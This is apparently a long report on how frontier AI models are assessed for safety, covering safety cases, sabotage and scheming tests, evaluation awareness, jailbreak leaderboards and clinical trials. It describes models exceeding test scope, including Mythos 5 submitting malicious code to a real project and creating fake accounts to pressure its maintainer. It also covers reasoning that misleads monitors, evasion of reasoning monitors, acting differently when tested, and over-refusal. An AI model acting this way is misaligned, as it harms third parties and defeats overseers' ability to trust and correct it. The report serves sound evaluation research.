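A developer can still make the argument for some other harms. METR's tests supported the view that Mythos 5 was still much worse than Anthropic's engineers at AI research. In AISI's 2025 report, models passed over 60% of tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet, compared with under 5% two years earlier. AISI thought the models would probably fail in real conditions, partly because they had trouble obtaining new computers and keeping access to them. That judgement is now a year old, and results in this field have changed within months, so a reviewer should repeat the tests before relying on it.

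Once a developer can no longer argue that people could not misuse a model, it can rely on safeguards instead only while the weights stay on its own servers. AISI finds that openly available models trail the leading models by four to six months, so Haigh expects them to reach hacking abilities comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. If Model M reached that level, its developer could no longer justify publishing the weights by arguing that people could not misuse them.

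### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. In May 2025 Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

They assumed the worst about the model's aims rather than trying to show that they were good, which would have been much harder. They argued that the model would need two abilities to do severe damage. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight has usually stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The other was at least basic situational awareness, which means that the model knows it is an AI model in a particular setting and can use that knowledge. They ran five tests of stealth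 and 11 of situational awareness.

If severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough, so the conclusion can still hold even if one set of tests is wrong. The model often failed to notice that it had to change a settings file to finish a task, which suggests it is unlikely to manage a long secret campaign against its developer. DeepMind published its tests, along with many objections to its own case, including that AI works faster than people, that staff may supervise it less closely, and that it might deliberately do badly in tests.

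### What the outside reviewers found

Six people, some of them new to safety cases, later reviewed DeepMind's argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months (about four person-months in total). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for arguing clearly and for publishing, but conclude that the case has important gaps as a justification for deployment. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to justify a deployment or intended it only as research.

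DeepMind did not specify whether its claim covered only the language model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. The reviewers therefore wrote their own description of a typical internal system, with 11 components that included access rules, monitoring and the people who approve the model's work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, but the other components can supply some of what it lacks. Instructions may contain facts about the model's surroundings that it could not have discovered, and a scaffold may divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless.

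The case was just as vague about where the model would be used. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Search and Google Cloud. It also relied on human oversight without describing who would check the model's work or who could stop it. So even an argument about inability depended partly on the particular deployment, and another company could not adopt it without showing that its own oversight was at least as strong.

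DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers considered this too informal because it set no measurable point at which the case would lapse. They also observed that developers try to improve planning, creativity and awareness of context to make a model more useful, so ordinary product development works against the safety case as soon as it is complete.

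The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to deceive a skilled overseer, and a model that can publish updates might do similar damage the same way.

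How strong these examples are as evidence depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's safety case did not define the term. Another of the company's papers describes it as significant harm to humanity, and the CrowdStrike outage may fall short of that. The reviewers set their own threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, which CrowdStrike exceeds and Knight Capital does not. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, whereas its argument was about scheming. But the main claim in its diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", does not mention scheming. The CrowdStrike example is a good reason to narrow that claim, and it weakens the argument that a scheming model would need stealth at the highest human level.

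The reviewers found the test evidence weaker than it appeared. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file. Only two of the five stealth tests, on whether the model could hide evidence of its actions and get past an automated monitor, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim that it lacked such abilities. In another stealth test, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time, which hardly shows that they can't do so. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was poor at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

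They also doubted that such tests could be enough on their own. Assuring a system that can cause severe harm typically requires showing that its probability of failure is around one in a billion. By the formula above, that would take about three billion attempts without a failure. No frontier developer could meet this standard by testing, so the reviewers also want other kinds of evidence, such as checks on how the developer builds and supervises its models. The request is sound, but they don't specify how much of that evidence would be enough.

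The review calls for some caution because the team had little contact with DeepMind, which may have had unpublished answers to some of the objections, and because it deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe. Yet the team saw most of the main problems when it first read the case. It writes that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions before doing more work. A regulator could do the same, much as ONR looks for fundamental problems before it examines a reactor design in detail.

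Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later tested whether another company could build on DeepMind's case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they imagined a manufacturer that wants a frontier coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They treated DeepMind's case as a possible "component" safety case, which covers the model and leaves the manufacturer to argue that its own controls are adequate. They concluded that customers would benefit from such cases but that frontier developers do not currently supply them.

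## Testing how a model behaves and how well its safeguards hold

A company that builds on a frontier model needs to know what the model can do, how it will act when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and whether its safeguards will stop people who do ask. The last two are harder to settle in a general review than the first, because they depend more on the situation.

### How conduct changes with the situation

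*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four frontier models for sabotage and confirmed no cases. The AI Security Institute called this encouraging, but warned that the tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

The starting point of a test can also change the result, so a reviewer who uses only one can miss sabotage. When AISI gave Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks, the model did not start any sabotage. AISI then gave it a record of earlier reasoning and actions that already led partway to sabotage. According to IST, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and frequently tried to disguise it.

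Two tests ranked the same pair of OpenAI models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulated exercises that AISI published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The tests measured different things, and AISI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a reason explained below. Still, either result would have poorly predicted the other. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caveat that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

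The 95% upper limit on a failure rate has the same weakness. It applies to real use only if the test situations are a representative sample of those the model will encounter, and nobody has a list of those situations for a general-purpose model.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can distort results in either direction. A test understates the danger if the model recognises that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than it would in real use. A test overstates the danger if the model concludes only that its surroundings are simulated and attacks a target it would otherwise leave alone, because it believes no real person could get hurt.

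Testers mainly measure evaluation awareness by searching the model's chain of thought for remarks about a test, asking the model afterwards what the exercise was for, or looking for a corresponding pattern in the network's internal activity. The first two methods can give very different results. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its chains of thought, but identified one 45% of the time when AISI asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose. The 2% figure is a minimum because written reasoning can be incomplete, and the 45% figure may be too high because asking the question can make the model suspect a test.

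AISI also counted the runs in which a model's reasoning contained a statement that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. This happened in 89% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. GPT-6 Astra might therefore have acted differently on the real internet, but its attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to OpenAI's system card (November 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Similar scores are weaker evidence of good conduct when the newer model recognises more of the tests,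 and reading its reasoning is a less reliable way to check its conduct when it is better at evading monitors.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose Model M behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the testers will measure a rate m:

m = (1 − a)r

Suppose the testers complete 300 runs without any misbehaviour. If every run was informative, the upper limit is about 1%. But if Model M recognised 90% of the tests, only 30 runs were informative, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the testers have learned nothing about r. They also have only a rough estimate of a, for the reasons above.

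### The replay of AISI's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

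AISI then replayed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access.

1. Researchers stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They condensed it into a summary of the kind that agents use to continue a long task when the full record no longer fits in their memory.
2. They made up to 16 edits to the summary. These added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet connection was real.
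3. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from its tools, or asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and was within the scope of the test.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run.

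An explicit prohibition did make a large difference. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 28%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that people would often put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

A general review that relies on a model's answers may miss how the model acts. Reviewers can easily ask a model thousands of questions about what would be harmful, and Mythos 5 would have passed such a test on this subject once it had enough evidence. But its answers did not predict what it did in the middle of a long, difficult task.

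The chain of thought was not a reliable guide either. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models. AISI describes this as a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training favoured finishing the task, but it had too little information about the training to test this.

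Bad reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic had found that its offline monitor would probably have missed similar conduct by Mythos 5 in an earlier incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the conduct in the AISI incident, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

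Other models shared the problem to varying degrees. In AISI's replay, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where they also answered that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct, so the result depends partly on the question. In Anthropic's own replay, which started from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

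### One hundred other scenarios

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI recorded how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when they did not, the main reason found in their reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
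|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its clean record may reflect limited ability more than good conduct. A better scaffold or an easier target could end that record. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped for the right reasons, at least according to its written reasoning.

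The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did much better. They also recognised the exercises as alignment tests far more often, and AISI could not determine how much of the improvement was real. A reviewer comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would face the same uncertainty, even with a fall from 60% to 0.3%.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway. Bad conduct in a test therefore deserves more weight than good conduct, although it doesn't give a reliable rate for ordinary use. All of AISI's evidence comes from hacking exercises, so a hospital couldn't use it to estimate how often Model M's triage tool might hide a mistake.

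### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

As of December 2026, the most complete outside assessment of the danger from misaligned models was METR's review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
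- Severe misalignment that affects a model's conduct generally is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, its knowledge of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
- Monitoring, restrictions on what models can reach, and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic considers most likely.

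Anthropic lists several ways in which it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

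METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

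In effect, METR accepted the argument that the model was unable to carry out a large, covert operation after finding the other arguments too weak. This is a reasonable way to weigh the evidence. Alignment tests are weak evidence if a model can recognise them, and so is monitoring if it misses things. Repeated failure at the tasks such an operation would require is more convincing, although a model could also fail on purpose.

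Such a conclusion can become outdated quickly. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns research ability rather than covert skill, but ordinary product development can raise both.

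### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal workings could give reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model is in a test but not in ordinary use. They can then weaken that pattern by adding to or subtracting from the activations, a method known as steering, and see whether the model behaves differently.

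Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They first trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use, and to treat a particular cue as a sign of a test. Steering then made the model write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the cue was present. The researchers calculated the steering adjustment from a copy of the model made before this training, so a reviewer might be able to use the method without already knowing what a model does differently in tests.

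The experiment was much easier than a real review, because the researchers knew which habit to look for and which cue triggered it. A frontier model might recognise tests from hundreds of small details. If it still behaves well after steering, it may be well behaved, or the steering may have missed some of those details. If it behaves badly, the steering may have exposed a hidden tendency or damaged the model. Reviewers can check for damage by making random adjustments of the same size, but they have no comparable check for missed details. They also need access to the weights, or a developer willing to run the experiment for them.

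For now, internal inspection can cast doubt on a reassuring test result more easily than it can confirm one. If Model M passes 300 tests but fails 40 of them when steered, while random adjustments cause no failures, reviewers should not rely on the original score.

### Comparing safeguards across companies

A model that never misbehaves on its own initiative can still help a malicious user. To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse certain requests. This refusal behavior is part of the weights, although fine-tuning can remove it. Developers also filter prompts and answers, and monitor the model's reasoning before it answers, but these safeguards are part of the system around the model.

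FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the safeguards of four leading models. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and with expert guidance into another 500, then ran the same attacks against every model. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

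| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs are estimates for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit, not market prices. The difference between the models is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. This difference is also good evidence that the weaker results were avoidable, because the other two companies had stopped the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that attackers can switch models, so strong safeguards at one company may only send them elsewhere.

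The two clean results don't rule out a large number of successful attacks. No successes in 1,000 random attacks puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate, but the building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks. If the 1,000 were a fair sample of these, a model with a perfect score could still be vulnerable to as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these can be more powerful.

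FAR.AI presents its Minimal Standard for Safeguards as necessary but not sufficient for security. A model that fails it can be broken with common methods that other developers already block. The standard is useful in a general review because a reviewer can reject a product for failing it without having to certify the products that pass.

Safeguards also need retesting with each new version. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in each of the other four domains. Settings can matter too, so a reference design should record whether reasoning was on. Cisco (2026) tested models against attacks spread over several messages and found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points.

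A model with a low rate of harmful answers can still have other faults. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on FAR.AI's test but would be useless, and sometimes dangerous. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a person in crisis who asks about suicide and receives only a refusal. Anthropic recommends that testers also measure how often a model rejects harmless requests. It also recommends testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

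The leaderboard scores complete products, so its results don't show which safeguard stopped an attack. Fable 5's result is therefore little evidence about Mythos 5, which lacks some of the filters. To separate the two kinds of protection, Model M's reviewers should run the attacks twice, first with the filters and monitors off, then with them on. Suppose 200 of 500 attacks succeed in the first round and none in the second. The chat app has passed, but all 200 attacks still work for anyone who has downloaded the weights, and the developer can't fix those copies. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once someone shares a working jailbreak for an open model, people can keep using it indefinitely.

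## Comparing a general review with tests of deployed systems

Whether Model M's 200 jailbreaks are dangerous depends on whether the filters are in place. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that people who examine only a model can learn very little about safety.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with few exceptions, a question about AI safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context. The essay is mainly about misuse.

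One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project has an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could be sure of never writing a phishing email only if it refused to write any email, including ordinary marketing.

They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information on creating pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells in a laboratory and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of never helping one. AISI's later tests showed that models can help with the laboratory work too, which weakens this example.

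Their third example is disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add misleading context.

The essay allows a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They still thought it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since this inconveniences users much less than blocking all emails. By that reasoning, a safeguard inside the model can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as long as refusing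 them all inconveniences users little.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Choosing between them takes skill, and O'Keefe finds it unhelpful to rule out either level with blanket statements. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, takes a similar view. It divides controls into those on training data, the weights and the surrounding system, and recommends combining them because each fails in a different way.

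### A persuasive email and a software flaw

Suppose Model M writes an email telling an accountant that a supplier has changed its bank details. The same email could be useful or fraudulent, depending on whether the supplier has actually changed them. Reviewers could measure how often people believe such emails, but a high score would reflect good business writing as much as an ability to commit fraud. The best protection is outside the model. An accountant who phones the supplier to confirm the change will stop the fraud no matter who wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this kind of harm, and O'Keefe's position is compatible with theirs.

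Now suppose Model M finds a flaw that lets anyone take over a widely used web server. Context still matters, because the server's owner would repair the flaw and a criminal would exploit it, and the model may be unable to tell which of them is asking. But neither can act until someone finds the flaw. The model's ability to find such flaws therefore matters in all four deployments, and reviewers can assess it without knowing who the users are.

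In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws compared with existing models and other tools. That was before Mythos Preview and the Astra models. Their recommended comparison is still sensible, but it would probably lead to a different conclusion for models with such hacking skills.

They also want testers to give early warning when AI can automate a whole attack, from gathering information about the victim to hiding the evidence. AISI already does much of this with its simulated networks. The two sides therefore agree more about what to measure than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree about whether measuring a model's abilities without a context counts as judging its safety.

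Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers have little incentive to search hard for abilities they cannot block, because they would have to admit to releasing a model they know can help attackers. This is a good argument for having outsiders do the search, whether or not it is called a safety review.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" for assessing a general-purpose model's abilities and safeguards without a particular application in mind, and "downstream" for the older practice of assessing a product where people will use it. The main precautions for a humanoid robot, for example, depend on where it is used. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need a reliable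 way to disable the robot before they approach it.

Downstream engineers usually start with a hazard, such as a pump set to give the wrong dose, and trace it back to the faults that could cause it. The car industry also has a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle will contain it. One of the three engineers advised on such an analysis for an electric motor, which might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. That engineer found it harder to analyse all the possible arrangements than one actual design, and a frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor.

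McDermid and colleagues propose a way to link the two kinds of work. Upstream testers would describe the general ways a model can go wrong, and downstream engineers would work out what each could mean in their own setting. Process engineers already use a set of prompts for this purpose: something is missing, present when it should not be, too large, or wrong. For example, if reviewers find that Model M tends to leave warnings out of short answers, the makers of the triage tool should ask what would happen if it left out a patient's chest pain. McDermid and colleagues describe this link as speculative, and nobody has yet shown that it works for a frontier model.

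Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. The paper draws on a school of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and the organisation around it. On this view, many researchers confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation manages the risk because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

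These examples show that a reliable component is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. They don't establish that general-purpose AI is unsafe, because an argument that no model can be called safe in isolation also rules out calling one unsafe in isolation. Dobbe's conclusion therefore also depends on the argument that general-purpose models are too complex and too hard to understand for engineers to control the hazards. That is a good reason for a hospital to prefer a simpler tool if one does the job, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to publish Model M's weights, because they have no particular setting to design for.

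Dobbe accepts that engineers can analyse reliability at the level of the model. So even on the strictest version of this view, reviewers can use a general review to report what a model does and how often it fails, as long as they do not present the result as proof that every product built on the model is safe.

### The same model in different settings

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the setting show how well the findings of such a report apply in other settings. Scaffolds and filters can change what a model achieves, as the results for Gemini 3 Pro and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, and can also change its scores on tests of conduct.

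In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks, asking largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The study scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average result by less than one percentage point, but the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and merges their answers.

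Part of that drop probably came from the test's format. The benchmark questions were mostly multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold often removed the options before the copies saw the question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical questions could raise or lower scores by about 5 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so these score changes don't show that the model became safer or more dangerous.

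The average effect concealed large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that relied on the average would have badly misjudged both. Gringras recommends testing every configuration separately and warns against basing deployment decisions on one combined safety score. An independent group should repeat the study, because Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the main tool used to build the tests.

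Another experiment compared how safe the same answers were for different people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. For highly vulnerable users, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

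The researchers tested whether users could solve this problem by describing their circumstances. They added up to five facts from the profiles to the questions, choosing either the facts people said they would mention or the ones professionals considered most relevant. Neither choice closed the gap. The team did not check o3's ratings against a large set of human ones, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Still, a reviewer who imagines an average user will tend to overlook the users who could be harmed most.

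Attackers can also use a deployed model together with other models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) describes how an attacker can split a harmful task, giving the difficult parts that look innocent to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy parts that are plainly malicious to a weaker model without safeguards. In the experiments, such pairs produced hacking scripts and manipulative posts far more often than either model alone. Reviewers of Model M could find that it refuses every harmful request and still miss that an attacker could use it for the innocent-looking parts of a harmful task.

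### What happened in clinics

Medicine provides the best evidence on how test scores compare with results in use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used other sources. The models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but the people who consulted them were no better than the control group at deciding what to do and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated users had predicted these difficulties.

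Professional training does not remove the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) compares this result with a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with a model's help, and they became more accurate overall but sometimes trusted the model when it was wrong.

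Two studies from Kenya show how a benchmark and a field trial can differ. The first, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 written cases. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Experienced physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and the models scored higher on nine of 11 measures. For how unlikely the advice was to cause harm, the models averaged between 4.54 and 4.81 out of 5 and the doctors averaged 3.68. Generating all of a model's answers cost less than $9.

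The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a trial of a system in daily use at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The system used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days.

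Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a clear benefit. Clinicians with the system wrote better notes and treatment plans.

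How clinicians responded to the advice may explain part of the result. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and rated 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

The two studies are compatible. The benchmark did not include GPT-4o, and it compared models with doctors, whereas the trial compared clinicians with and without a model's help. But the large differences on written cases did not translate into similarly large improvements in patients' health.

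Field trials have limits too. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics in the trial already had regular audits and peer review, so the same system might help more or do more harm elsewhere.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an earlier audit of a similar system, also in 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians found harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 other cases, the system's advice fully removed a risk from the clinician's first draft. Reviewers could have counted the harmful recommendations by testing the model alone, but they would not have known that clinicians would copy more than half of them.

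The closest published study to Model M's triage tool is *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used messages instead of arriving patients. It tested ways of identifying hazardous cases among 2,000 real text messages from people with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for those on low incomes. The tools, tested alone and in combination, included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a decision system already in use. Physicians judged 8% of the messages hazardous. In a set of 41 scripted cases, 66% were hazardous, and the language was much less colloquial.

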